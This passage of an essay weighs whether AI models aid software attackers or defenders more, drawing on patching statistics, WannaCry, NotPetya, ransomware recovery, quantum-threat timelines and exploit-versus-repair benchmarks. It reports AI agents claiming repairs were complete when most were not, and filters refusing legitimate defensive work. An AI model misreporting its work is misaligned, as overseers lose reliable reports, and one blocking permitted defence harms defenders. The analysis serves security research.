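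The usual source on how quickly defenders patch flaws is Verizon's yearly report on data breaches. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, before AI-found flaws arrived in large numbers, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out. It looks at flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists as already exploited by attackers. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a listed flaw fully, up from 32 the year before, and fully patched only 26% of them, down from 38%. Since most of the flaws were never fully patched, the 43-day median presumably covers only those that were. The Center for Internet Security mistakenly calls the figure a mean, which would change what it shows.

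Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with patching data, reports a median of 9 days from detection to repair. This probably differs from Verizon's figure because the two measure different things. Qualys counts each flaw on each machine separately (Abbasi 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*), while Verizon measures the time until an organisation has fully patched a flaw. A company that fixes most of its computers in a week and the last few in six weeks looks quick on Qualys's measure and slow on Verizon's, though an attacker may need only one of those last few.

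Moody's October figure of 87 days apparently counts from public disclosure, which can come well before an organisation notices that it has the flaw. The security-ratings company Bitsight collected the data behind this figure in February 2026, on flaws disclosed over the previous two years. Organisations took longer to fix flaws with no known exploitation, with a median of 107 days.

| Company | What it measures | Clock starts at | Figure |
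|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | First exploitation in 2025 | Patch release | −7 days (mean) |
| Moody's | First exploitation in 2025 | Public disclosure | 44 days (mean) |
| Qualys | Repair of a listed flaw on one machine | Detection | 9 days (median) |
| Verizon | Full repair of a listed flaw | Detection | 43 days (median) |
| Moody's | Repair of a flaw known to be in use by attackers | Public disclosure, apparently | 87 days (median) |

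The figures of −7 and 87 days are for different flaws and start at different moments, so subtracting one from the other does not give a remedy lag of 94 days. Both are still consistent with the same order of events. For the flaws that attackers use, serious harm usually starts before the patch or within weeks of it, and many organisations take longer than that to install the patch.

But most flaws never harm anybody. Attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026 (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*). An organisation that could identify those flaws in advance would need to patch very few urgently. Qualys found that some organisations manage this, and that its customers had repaired 63.7 million cases of flaws before CISA listed them, 30% more than a year earlier. The total number of cases grew by 78%, though, so the share they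 fixed early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

Qualys found the same pattern in repairs made after CISA lists a flaw. The median repair time held steady at 9 days, but 35% of cases were still open four weeks after listing, up from 27% the year before, and about 9% stayed open with no prospect of repair. Teams worked as fast as before but had far more flaws to fix. Abbasi concludes that only automatic repair can close the gap. Qualys sells tools for this purpose, though the figures would suggest the same conclusion to readers with nothing to sell.

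### WannaCry

A patch protects only the computers on which it is installed. Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows on 14 March 2017. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a tool, stolen from the US National Security Agency, that exploited the flaw. Many computers still lacked the fix on 12 May, when criminals released WannaCry, a program that used the flaw to spread from computer to computer without anyone opening a file, then locked each machine and demanded money. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

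The UK's National Audit Office (2017), in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS*, found that the attack disrupted at least a third of hospital trusts in England and that hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had sent out alerts in March and April telling hospitals to install the patch. The patch would have worked on most of the infected machines, because they ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported.

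The flaw that WannaCry exploited had been found and confirmed, and a patch written and released, 59 days before the attack. Only the installation was late. Moody's now puts the median time to fix flaws linked to ransomware (software that locks files for money) at about 59 days for the companies it rates, which fix these flaws faster than any others. At that pace, about half of the cases would still have been unpatched on the day WannaCry struck.

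Within hours, a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped WannaCry's spread by registering a web address he had found in its code. Copies that could reach the address stopped locking files and spreading. This worked because of a lucky accident in the design of that one program, so the patch was still necessary. On 27 June another attack, NotPetya, used the same flaw along with other ways of spreading, although the patch was by then 105 days old and WannaCry had been widely reported. The White House later estimated the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion.

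According to the Washington Post, the National Security Agency used the tool for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that somebody had stolen the tool. Throughout that time, the agency knew enough to have Windows computers repaired as well as to attack them, so it could have acted earlier.

### Organisations and devices that patches miss

The hospitals hit by WannaCry were not unusually careless. Someone has to test a patch before installing it, and installing it can mean shutting down equipment that staff are using. Organisations with little money and few technical staff do this slowly. Moody's Ratings (2026) finds that telecommunications companies and education bodies patch more slowly than others, and that sectors with more listed flaws open beyond 45 days go on to have more cyber incidents. This correlation between sectors can't show how much the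 slow patching itself contributed.

Slow patching has already exposed schools to attack. PaperCut, which makes print management software, released a patch for a serious flaw on 8 March 2023, and attackers were exploiting the flaw by mid-April. In May, the FBI and CISA warned that a ransomware group had used it against schools and colleges early that month. Education bodies ran about 68% of the PaperCut servers in the United States that were reachable from the internet.

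Companies with more than 10,000 employees have more unpatched listed flaws than smaller ones because they have more machines, according to SecureWorld's *The Vulnerability Velocity*. But they can afford staff to work through the list. Smaller firms have often been safe because they weren't worth an attacker's time, and Moody's analysts expect AI to change this by making attacks cheaper.

A well-run company also depends on less well-run suppliers, and patching its own systems doesn't fix their security problems. Verizon found that outside suppliers played a part in nearly half of all breaches, up 60% in a year. Only 23% of these suppliers had completely fixed missing multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts. Fixing half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions took close to eight months.

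Some devices can't receive a patch. Microsoft stopped issuing routine updates for Windows XP in 2014, and released an emergency patch for it after WannaCry had spread. Hospital scanners often run an old version of Windows that only the scanner's manufacturer may change. In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were taking over home routers whose makers no longer updated them, and told owners to replace them. Most owners don't know that router makers issue updates. From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require manufacturers to supply security updates for at least five years in most cases, but it won't cover devices already in people's homes.

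Network equipment attracts attackers for related reasons. About 14% of the flaws exploited in the first eight months of 2026 affected security appliances and other devices at the edge of a network. Kutscher notes that such devices often can't run the usual security software, and that in some cases intruders have stayed on them for nearly 400 days, despite reboots and standard repairs. In such cases, installing the patch keeps out new intruders but doesn't remove one already on the device.

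### Whether defenders can find every flaw

The case for optimism is that a program contains a limited number of flaws. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, concluded from the 271 fixes that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Garfinkel and Dafoe described this pattern, in which more searching by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders in the end.

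Mozilla offered some evidence that the supply of flaws is limited. Its engineers had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Mythos seems to be working quickly through a stock of flaws that experts would recognise but had never had time to find. The supply would look unlimited if each stronger model turned up stranger flaws that no person would ever have noticed.

Other evidence is less encouraging. The search with Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities, and Mythos found 271 two versions later. Nobody could have known from the earlier search how much it had missed, and nobody yet knows how much Mythos missed. Moody's cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that open-weight models trail the leading ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten. A company that searches its code once with the best available model may have less than a year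 before attackers can download an equally capable one, so it needs to keep searching with newer models to stay ahead.

Programmers also have to stop adding new flaws. Anthropic expects that developers will eventually use such models to catch flaws before releasing a program, but it describes the present as a dangerous interim in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly. The figures seem to fit that description. The expected improvement depends on developers checking new code as thoroughly as Mozilla checked its old code, while AI is also helping them write much more of it.

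One sign that the stock of undiscovered flaws is running low would be finding fewer in each repeated search of the same program with an equally strong model. The monthly total of disclosures, still above 10,000 in August, can't settle the question, because an early rush of discoveries would be expected whether or not the stock is finite. AI's share of that total is also uncertain, because the records have no standard way of marking flaws that AI found, and cloud companies often fix such flaws on their own servers without publishing anything.

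Those cloud companies are in the best position because they run the program for their customers, so releasing a patch also installs it and attackers get no old version to exploit. Firefox comes close to this by updating itself. For programs like these, Holley may well be right. But if a router's maker has stopped issuing updates, nobody will fix its flaws even if all of them are found.

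## Tests that give the same AI both the attack and the repair

Records of real attacks and patches can't show whether an AI model is better at breaking software or at fixing it, because they also reflect volunteers' spare time, hospitals' maintenance schedules and the skill of particular criminals. Researchers can remove those influences by giving one model the same software and the same time limit for both tasks. According to the defensive symmetry argument, the skill that finds and exploits a weakness is largely the skill that removes it. If so, the two success rates should be close. These experiments test that premise more directly than any other evidence, but they can't test the argument's other premises, about who has more money or who gets access.

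### A contest with one model on both sides

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, set Claude Sonnet 4 against itself in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training site for security specialists. In each match, two teams received identical machines with security flaws and had 15 minutes to defend their own and break into the other team's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, so the matches produced 46 results for attack and 46 for defense.

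| Outcome | Teams, out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the other team's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and the service stayed fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| The same, and nobody got in | 7 | 15.2% |

On the raw count, defenders succeeded 54.3% of the time and attackers 28.3%. If the two rates were equal, a gap this large would turn up only about 2% of the time. The defenders' lead disappeared when a repair counted only if the service stayed up throughout. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and lost points for the disruption.

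Balassone and colleagues call the stricter result near-parity, but 46 results are too few to establish that. The figures are consistent with anything from a 22-point lead for attackers to a 14-point lead for defenders. The last row is also hard to interpret, because a defender got credit when the attacker simply failed. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. The scores are also out of date, since Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025.

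### Exploiting and repairing the same flaws

In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 40 software flaws for which companies had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485. They told each agent about a flaw and gave it up to three attempts to exploit the flaw in one task and up to three to patch it in another. They ran two of the models in a commercial coding tool and in a plainer agent that could only type commands.

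| Model | Agent software | Exploited | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-high | OpenAI's Codex CLI | 47.5% | 90% |
| o3-high | Plain agent | 37.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic's Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Plain agent | 67.5% | 60% |

Both models were much better at repair when they had the coding tools, and slightly better at attack when they didn't. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the tools help an agent edit files, which is necessary for a patch but may not be for an exploit. A comparison of attack and repair therefore measures the agent software as well as the model, and companies have built the best of that software for writing code. Newer models have since beaten all of these scores, as well as those on a third task, in which agents had to find a flaw without help and the best of them managed 12.5%.

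OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a similar test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. This time the AI did better at attack than repair. GPT-5.3-Codex stole the funds in 72% of the attack tasks and fixed 41.5% of the flaws in the repair tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. OpenAI says this is because an attacker has a clear goal and can keep trying until the money is gone, while a repairer has to remove a subtle flaw without breaking anything else.

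That comparison is imprecise because the attack tasks covered 24 flaws and the repair tasks 45, as Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* notes. Better evidence comes from runs in which the agents received hints about where the flaw was, which raised the success rate from 63% to 96% for attack and from 39% to 94% for repair. Most of the gap therefore seems to have come from the difficulty of finding the flaw, and agents that knew where to look were about as good at repair as at attack. This is some of the best evidence for the symmetry claim.

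The audit firm OpenZeppelin (2026) found that at least four of the flaws EVMbench labels high severity could not be exploited in practice. Some of the flaws may also have been in the models' training data, since most of the audits were public before the models came out. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) therefore tested agents on 22 real thefts that happened after the models' release. The best agent found 65% of the flaws behind them, but in 110 attempts no agent completed a theft. The result is encouraging for defenders, who can often fix a flaw without working out how to exploit it. But the paper did not test repair, and its tests finished in March 2026, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the finding that no agent could complete a theft probably no longer holds.

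The largest recent comparison is *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026). Three AI systems each tried to attack and to repair the same 209 publicly known flaws in how programs handle memory. For each flaw, they started both tasks from the same crash report.

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
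| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were better at attacking than repairing, by margins too large to attribute to chance. GPT-5.3-Codex was better at repairing than attacking, but the difference could be due to chance. The two OpenAI models ran in the same agent software, and the newer one, GPT-5.5, made 40 more successful attacks than GPT-5.3-Codex but only three more successful repairs. One pair of models can't establish a trend, but if other releases followed the same pattern, each would help attackers more than defenders.

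Heldt and colleagues also tested seven systems on five pieces of software whose flaws had no published solutions, scoring each task from 0 to 1. Repair scores were higher on two of the five and attack scores on three, and on two of those three no system scored above 0 for repair. Kimi K3, the open-weight model whose release prompted July's open letter, averaged 0.52 for attack and 0.13 for repair. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.13 for attack and 0.23 for repair. On a separate set of cryptographic tasks, repair scores were clearly higher. Attack and repair are scored by different criteria, so 0.5 for one isn't equivalent to 0.5 for the other, and the researchers chose software they knew well. Still, whether attack or repair scored higher varied with the model and the program.

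### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 projects built from widely used open-source software. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 in language model credit, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest's design and results.

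The organisers planted 63 flaws that counted for points. Together the teams found 54 and patched 43, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. DARPA has also given the number of planted flaws as 70, probably because it included projects left out of the scoring. DARPA's results page describes the 43 patches as 68% of the flaws identified, but they are 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 found. At the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37% and patched 25%.

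A patch took 45 minutes on average. The widely quoted cost of $152 is for any successful task, including proving that a flaw existed or assessing someone else's bug report, so it isn't the price of a patch. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They produced 11 patches for these, all in Java programs. They found six real flaws in C programs and patched none, according to slides from the final published by the security company Trail of Bits.

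These figures compare finding flaws with repairing them, rather than attacks with repairs. A team could prove a flaw by supplying an input that crashed the program, which is far short of a break-in. The scoring also favoured repair, with up to six points for a patch and two for a proof. The final is therefore strong evidence that AI systems can find and patch a flaw in under an hour, but weak evidence about whether attackers or defenders gain more. Its scores are also dated, because the systems used models from mid-2025.

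### How to tell whether a repair worked

A successful attack proves itself, because somebody can see the stolen file or the crashed program. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, point out that a repair doesn't. A patch may stop the one attack that the tester tries and leave variants of it open, or may stop the attack by disabling the feature that users need. Researchers have set the standard at different heights:

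| Test | An attack succeeds if | A repair succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Heldt and colleagues, 209 flaws | It triggers the fault | The patched program builds and the fault no longer appears |
| BountyBench | It works on the flawed version but not on a repaired one | The known exploit fails and the program passes its health checks |
| EVMbench | It takes the money | The known exploit fails and the original tests still pass |
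| CWE-bench | (no attack tasks) | Every exploit for the planted flaws fails and the program's tests still pass |

CWE-bench, from November 2026, is the best guide to current repair ability. It has 250 tasks, made by planting flaws in real open-source programs. Each agent received a program and a description of the threats to it, but wasn't told what was wrong, where, or in how many places. Each attempt could last an hour. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, succeeding in 67.1% of attempts at an average cost of $1.85. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 57.6% at an average cost of $0.04. Twenty of the tasks were not solved by any agent.

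Given four attempts at each task, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 79.2% at least once. That figure overstates how well defenders would do, because they would also have to identify which of the four patches works. The benchmark's makers can tell because they planted the flaws and wrote the exploits. An attacker doesn't need that knowledge, because a successful attempt lets them in. Repeated attempts are therefore worth more to attackers unless defenders have an equally reliable check.

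Passing such a check may not be enough. Heldt and colleagues looked at 524 points in their tests at which a defender had stopped the original exploit, and found that another exploit still worked at 92 (18%). Some of the repairs were half-finished, so the rate for finished ones could be lower. In another experiment, attacking agents that could read each patch and try to get round it won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. But attackers also won a round when the defender's patch broke the program, and the researchers examined only five rounds in detail. The result is therefore better evidence that the agents rarely produced a complete repair than that attackers can get round almost any patch.

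Asking more of a repair than of an attack is fair up to a point. It makes sense to require that the program still works and that the patch survives a second attack, because a hospital can't use a patch that stops its scanners, and attackers come back. All-or-nothing marking goes further. In CWE-bench, a patch that closes nine of ten weak points fails, although it might keep most attackers out until somebody fixes the tenth. Graders can also fail a correct repair because it differs from the one they expected. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues replaced such checks with checks of how the program behaves, and had people review every task.

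A fair comparison would raise the standard for attacks as well. Making a test program crash is much easier than stealing from a company, as the 110 failed thefts suggest. A test with a lenient standard for attacks and a strict one for repairs will overstate the attackers' advantage, and the reverse will hide it.

### Whether extra computing helps attackers more

Attackers may also get more for their money when they let a model work longer. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on 39 hacking puzzles and 31 questions about the computer logs of a fictional company that had suffered two attacks. Most runs could cost up to $2.10 per puzzle or question. The paper also estimated what each model would have scored with a limit of $0.80. The share in brackets, calculated from the paper's scores, is the proportion of the points missed at $0.80 that the model gained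 with the extra money.

| Model | Hacking puzzles, $0.80 → full budget | Log questions, $0.80 → full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% (42%) | 91.3% → 93.9% (30%) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% (43%) | 73.0% → 73.0% (0%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% (30%) | 74.1% → 81.0% (27%) |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra computing helps attack tasks more consistently than investigation. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 percentage points on the puzzles and only 2.6 on the logs, but it had little room to improve on the logs, where it had already scored 91.3%. GPT-5.5 gained more on the logs. After adjusting for each model's room to improve, only DeepSeek v4 Flash shows a large difference between the two tasks. Doubling its budget again, to $4.20, raised its score on the logs by just 0.9 points. The researchers think the extra money often went on more searches after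 the model had already missed the vital clue.

The log questions are also public and date from 2017. Without access to the logs, GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 50%, probably because they had seen the answers in training. Answering questions about an attack tests only the noticing step of the remedy chain, so the study can't show whether extra computing helps with repair.

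Its findings on refusals may matter more for the argument about open models. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the hacking puzzles but still earned 88.4% of the points on the logs. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of the 117, but solved 87.2% of the puzzles in a later run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account. In this test the filters blocked attack work and let most of the defensive work through. At Hugging Face, filters had blocked the defenders too.

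### What the tests leave out

In the DARPA final, the average patch took 45 minutes. *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that the organisers checked the submitted patches by hand after the contest, which the 45 minutes don't include. Outside a contest, a patch also needs approval, compatibility testing and installation. Verizon's median of 43 days for full patching would hardly change if writing the patch took no time.

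The tests also leave out some of the difficulties attackers face. Only the Hack The Box matches had an opponent working against the attacker in real time, and those lasted 15 minutes. In most of the other tests, nobody watched for intruders, locked accounts or disconnected machines. Real attackers must also choose a target and avoid getting caught.

Tests penalize wrong repairs lightly. In the DARPA final, a team that got half of its submissions wrong on a project lost about 6% of its points for that project. In a hospital, a bad patch can shut down equipment, and staff may stop looking for a flaw that a patch only seems to have fixed. Heldt and colleagues found that, on software with unpublished flaws, 9 of the 12 repairs that agents claimed were complete had not earned full marks. A defender who relied on those claims would have left most of the flaws at least partly open, and might not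 have found out until somebody broke in.

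## Locked, wiped and stolen data

Even a perfect patch doesn't help with files that an intruder has already locked, wiped or copied. Returning something to an earlier state requires some record of that state. Someone who burns the only copy of a novel can't write it out again, and the novelist can do so only from memory. If a harm destroys the last record, nobody can undo it, including the person who caused it.

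Computer files show this unusually clearly because copies are exact. The owner of a wiped file can restore it perfectly if one good copy survives, but otherwise no amount of skill will bring it back.

### A harm built to be undone

Encryption uses a key, in effect a very long secret number, to turn a file into apparent nonsense. Anyone with the right key can recover the original file. Ransomware attackers encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key. Everything else needed to recover the files is still on the victim's disks.

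*Automated Dynamic Analysis of Ransomware* (2016) explains that recovering data without the key is generally infeasible unless the criminals made a mistake in their encryption. It also mentions cases in which the key was lost by accident and the attackers had kept no copy. Those attackers had caused the harm and were being offered money to reverse it, but they could not recover the data either.

Ransomware is a rare modern counterpart to the spear of Achilles, which could heal the wound it had made, since the criminals who lock the data normally keep the key. They keep it because victims pay only if they expect to get their files back. According to *Ransomware* (2022), 98% of the companies that paid in the second half of 2019 received a working decryption tool, and the makers of one strain offered technical support.

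Anyone else who obtains the key can also unlock the files. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) describes how the Dutch police tricked a group called DeadBolt into releasing 155 keys in October 2022. DeadBolt's system released keys automatically, so the police sent ransom payments and cancelled them before they went through. In 2024 police forces from several countries took over the systems of LockBit, a group that rented its ransomware to other criminals. That May, the UK's National Crime Agency reported in *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* that it and its partners held more than 2,500 keys, and that it had contacted nearly 240 British victims. A victim who had kept the locked files might therefore still recover them years later.

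### What a ransom buys

On 7 May 2021 criminals locked computers belonging to Colonial Pipeline, whose main line carries 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Its chief executive decided the same day to pay the $4.4 million ransom, according to Verdict, but the pipeline stayed shut for five days. Fortune (2021) reported, citing a person familiar with the recovery, that the criminals' decryption tool was so slow that Colonial kept restoring its systems from its own backups.

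Most figures on how well payment works come from companies that sell protection against ransomware. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), from the security company Sophos, reports the largest recent survey, which the research firm Vanson Bourne ran in early 2026. In it, 1,214 organisations reported having data encrypted in the previous year. Of these, 66% used backups to recover, 48% paid and got data back, and 2% recovered nothing. Since only 98% recovered anything, at least 16% must have both paid and used backups, as Colonial did.

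Sophos doesn't report how much of their data the payers recovered. The backup company Veeam does, and its figures are much bleaker. In Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion*, only 10% of organisations that paid recovered more than 90% of their data, and most recovered less than half. Veeam gains from pessimism about ransoms because its product is an alternative to paying. But its 2026 survey, described in ITPro's *Security leaders overconfident about ransomware recovery*, also reflects poorly on backups. Victims of all kinds recovered 72% of the affected data on average, and only 28% recovered everything.

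A survey by the security company Proofpoint found that, among victims who paid, 56% regained access after one payment, 37% faced a second demand and 2% never regained access, according to TechRadar's *Bad news — paying a ransomware demand might cause hackers to come back*. This doesn't contradict Veeam's findings, because an organisation can regain access to its network and still find many files damaged. Together, the surveys suggest that victims who pay usually recover something, but seldom everything.

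Recovering data also takes far longer than losing it. Sophos found that 55% of attacked organisations fully recovered within a week, while 17% took more than a month. Those figures include attacks that defenders stopped before any data was encrypted, so victims with locked files probably took longer.

Organisations seem to be relying less on attackers to restore their data. In Britain, the share that recovered data from backups rose from 39% to 78% in a year, while the share that paid the ransom and got data back fell from 54% to 18%, according to Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the UK 2026* (2026).

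### NotPetya

NotPetya, the attack of 27 June 2017 that used the same Windows flaw as WannaCry, also displayed a ransom demand on its victims' screens. Victims were told to send a code with their payment so that the attackers could identify the right key, but analysts at the security company Kaspersky soon found that the code was random and no key could be worked out from it. The attackers caused about $10 billion of damage that they could not have repaired even if paid, and they probably never meant to repair it. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, which did not rely on ransoms for income.

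Maersk, the Danish firm that then carried about a fifth of the world's shipping containers, was one of the companies worst hit by NotPetya. The systems on its ships still worked, but the company couldn't take new cargo, and the gates at its ports wouldn't open. According to a WIRED report quoted in TimeMachineGo's *Sobering account of the NotPetya cyberattack* (2018), staff found backups of almost all the individual servers, between three and seven days old, but none of the domain controllers, the machines that record how the network is arranged and who may use which part of it.

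Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, and each copied its data to the others so that any of them could replace one that broke. This didn't protect against an attack that wiped them all at once. After calling hundreds of colleagues around the world, the staff found one intact controller in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it before the attack, according to Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018). Maersk then reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. It estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million, according to Business Knowledge's *Maersk’s NotPetya Meltdown*.

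Undoing NotPetya's harm to Maersk therefore depended on one disconnected computer in Ghana. The attackers' skill didn't enable them to undo it. Better AI might have helped the staff reinstall machines faster, but it couldn't have recovered the lost records from wiped disks. Giving attackers and defenders the same model makes their skills more equal, but a defender still needs a copy of whatever the attacker erased.

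Defenders can prepare even for attacks that nobody has thought of yet, because a backup that attackers can't reach helps against any attack that locks or wipes data. A vaccine works only against particular viruses, and a patch only against a particular flaw. Many organisations still lack what Maersk lacked, a backup of the systems that control who can log in. Semperis, which sells tools for recovering these systems, reports in its *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026) that 87% of attacks compromised them and only half of the victims had dedicated backups.

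### Stolen data has no key

Unlike someone whose data has been locked or wiped, a victim of data theft usually still has the data, so undoing the theft would mean removing it from everybody else. The victim can't check a criminal's promise that no other copy exists, as they could check a decryption key by opening a file. The same problem arises when someone copies a model's weights.

Many victims have paid for that promise anyway. Before the police operation, advisers often recommended paying LockBit, reasoning that a criminal business had good reason to keep its word, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). Coveware, a Veeam company that handles extortion cases for victims, points out that nobody could check whether LockBit did so. In February 2024, the National Crime Agency announced in *International investigation disrupts the world’s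 most harmful cyber crime group* that LockBit's systems still held data from victims who had paid. Investigators later established that the group did not routinely delete stolen data after payment.

The same argument from self-interest had worked fairly well for decryption keys, because a victim notices at once when a key fails and other people hear about it. A criminal who secretly keeps a copy of the data loses no reputation until somebody finds it, and can still sell it or use it to make a second demand.

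PowerSchool, an American company whose software holds records for thousands of schools, paid attackers to delete data they had stolen in a December 2024 break-in. *PowerSchool paid a hacker's extortion demand* (Dissent, 2025) reports that the company told schools it had watched the deletion and believed the data was gone. By May 2025, somebody was sending extortion demands to the schools themselves. PowerSchool said the extortionists had contacted four districts, while officials in North Carolina said staff in more than 20 districts there had received demands, according to Whiteboard Advisors. PowerSchool said it had known the attackers might keep the data, but had thought paying was the best way to stop them publishing it (Education Week, 2025).

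Even a thief who keeps a promise to delete stolen data may not be able to undo the theft, because others may have copies. In June 2026 a group called Icarus broke into Klue, a software company, and took millions of its customers' sales records. Coveware reports that after somebody apparently paid for deletion, a separate criminal group had the victims' names and samples of the data. Victims seem to have learned that paying for deletion is unreliable. In the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of Coveware's clients whose data was stolen but not encrypted paid, the lowest share it has recorded.

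Making stolen information useless can limit some of the damage from a theft. The stolen PowerSchool data included a limited number of passwords, which schools can change quickly. It also included names, some Social Security numbers and medical notes, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A Social Security number is very hard to replace, and a child's medical history cannot be replaced at all.

### Data copied now and read later

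A thief who steals encrypted data without the key can't read it, but can keep it until there is a way to break the encryption. Much of the data that crosses the internet depends on public-key encryption, which lets two computers with no previous contact set up a shared secret over an open line. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations very quickly, could break the kinds of public-key encryption now in wide use. Someone with such a machine could then read messages recorded many years earlier.

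Replacement methods that should resist quantum computers already exist, and the United States standardised the main one in 2024. Switching to them is slow and protects only what people send afterwards because, as *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) puts it, the change "cannot rewrite the past".

The mathematician Michele Mosca reduced the problem to three lengths of time. In the notation of Mosca (2017), in *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk*, X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y is the number of years needed to change systems, and Z is the number of years until somebody can break the present code. There is cause for worry if

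X + Y > Z

The last message under the old system is sent in year Y and must stay secret until year X + Y. If the code is broken before then, anyone who recorded the message can read it, and no later repair will make it secret again.

Suppose that changing an organisation's systems takes 8 years from the end of 2026, and that the encryption is broken after 15 years, in 2041. Both numbers are invented, and nobody knows how long the encryption will last.

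| Data | Years it must stay secret (X) | X + Y | Messages exposed if somebody recorded them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price list | 2 | 10 | None |
| Business contract | 10 | 18 | Those sent from 2031 until the change is complete in 2034 |
| Diplomatic cable | 25 | 33 | Those sent from 2016 until the change is complete in 2034 |

A cable sent today must stay secret until 2051, so its contents would be readable ten years too early. Changing every system tomorrow wouldn't protect that cable or any other recorded since 2016. The contracts also fail Mosca's test, but all the exposed ones are future contracts, and an organisation that finished the change in five years instead of eight would expose none of them. So if X alone is greater than Z, the harm to data already recorded can't be repaired. If only the sum is greater than Z, the organisation can still prevent the harm by changing its systems faster.

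Secrecy periods of 25 years or more are common, though most data doesn't need nearly that long. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) lists 25, 50 and 75 years for classified government documents, and the patient's lifetime for medical records. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) weighs the quantum threat against ordinary security risks in four public systems, using assumed costs, and finds that it clearly changes which system to fix first only where data must stay secret for decades. It also finds that the date when the encryption is broken matters far less than how much valuable data flows through a system and how much of it is new each year. Protecting new data is therefore still worthwhile after the deadline for old data has passed. A hospital that has already exposed its 2020 records, for example, can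 still protect those it will create in 2035.

It is unclear how much encrypted data anyone has stored. A US executive order of June 2026 warns that foreign actors may already be collecting it, according to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). AI, as well as quantum computers, may threaten encryption. TechRadar's *Tech giants just backed the NSA's call for tighter security* reported that in early December 2026 eight large technology companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, urged organisations to move to the new methods "as soon as possible" because of recent advances in AI. An earlier break makes Z smaller and exposes more of what people have already sent.

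Google plans to finish its own switch to quantum-resistant encryption by 2029, while the G7 countries are aiming for 2034 and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre for 2035, according to TechRadar's *The quantum countdown*. If the old encryption were broken in 2041, a message sent under it in 2035 that needed to stay secret for 25 years would be readable 19 years too soon.

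## False claims and corrections

A false claim ought to be easier to undo than the theft of a file. A thief can't unread the file and people can't unhear a lie, but they can stop believing it. Anyone who knows a subject well enough to invent a convincing lie about it may well know enough to refute it, and publishing the refutation costs almost nothing.

Correcting a false claim depends on several steps. Somebody has to notice the claim, check it and publish a correction, which then has to reach the people who saw the claim and convince them. The person who made up the claim skipped the checking. Convincing people is also less reliable than installing a software patch, because a patch replaces the faulty code, while a correction leaves the false claim in people's memories and gives them something to weigh against it.

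### How false news spread on Twitter

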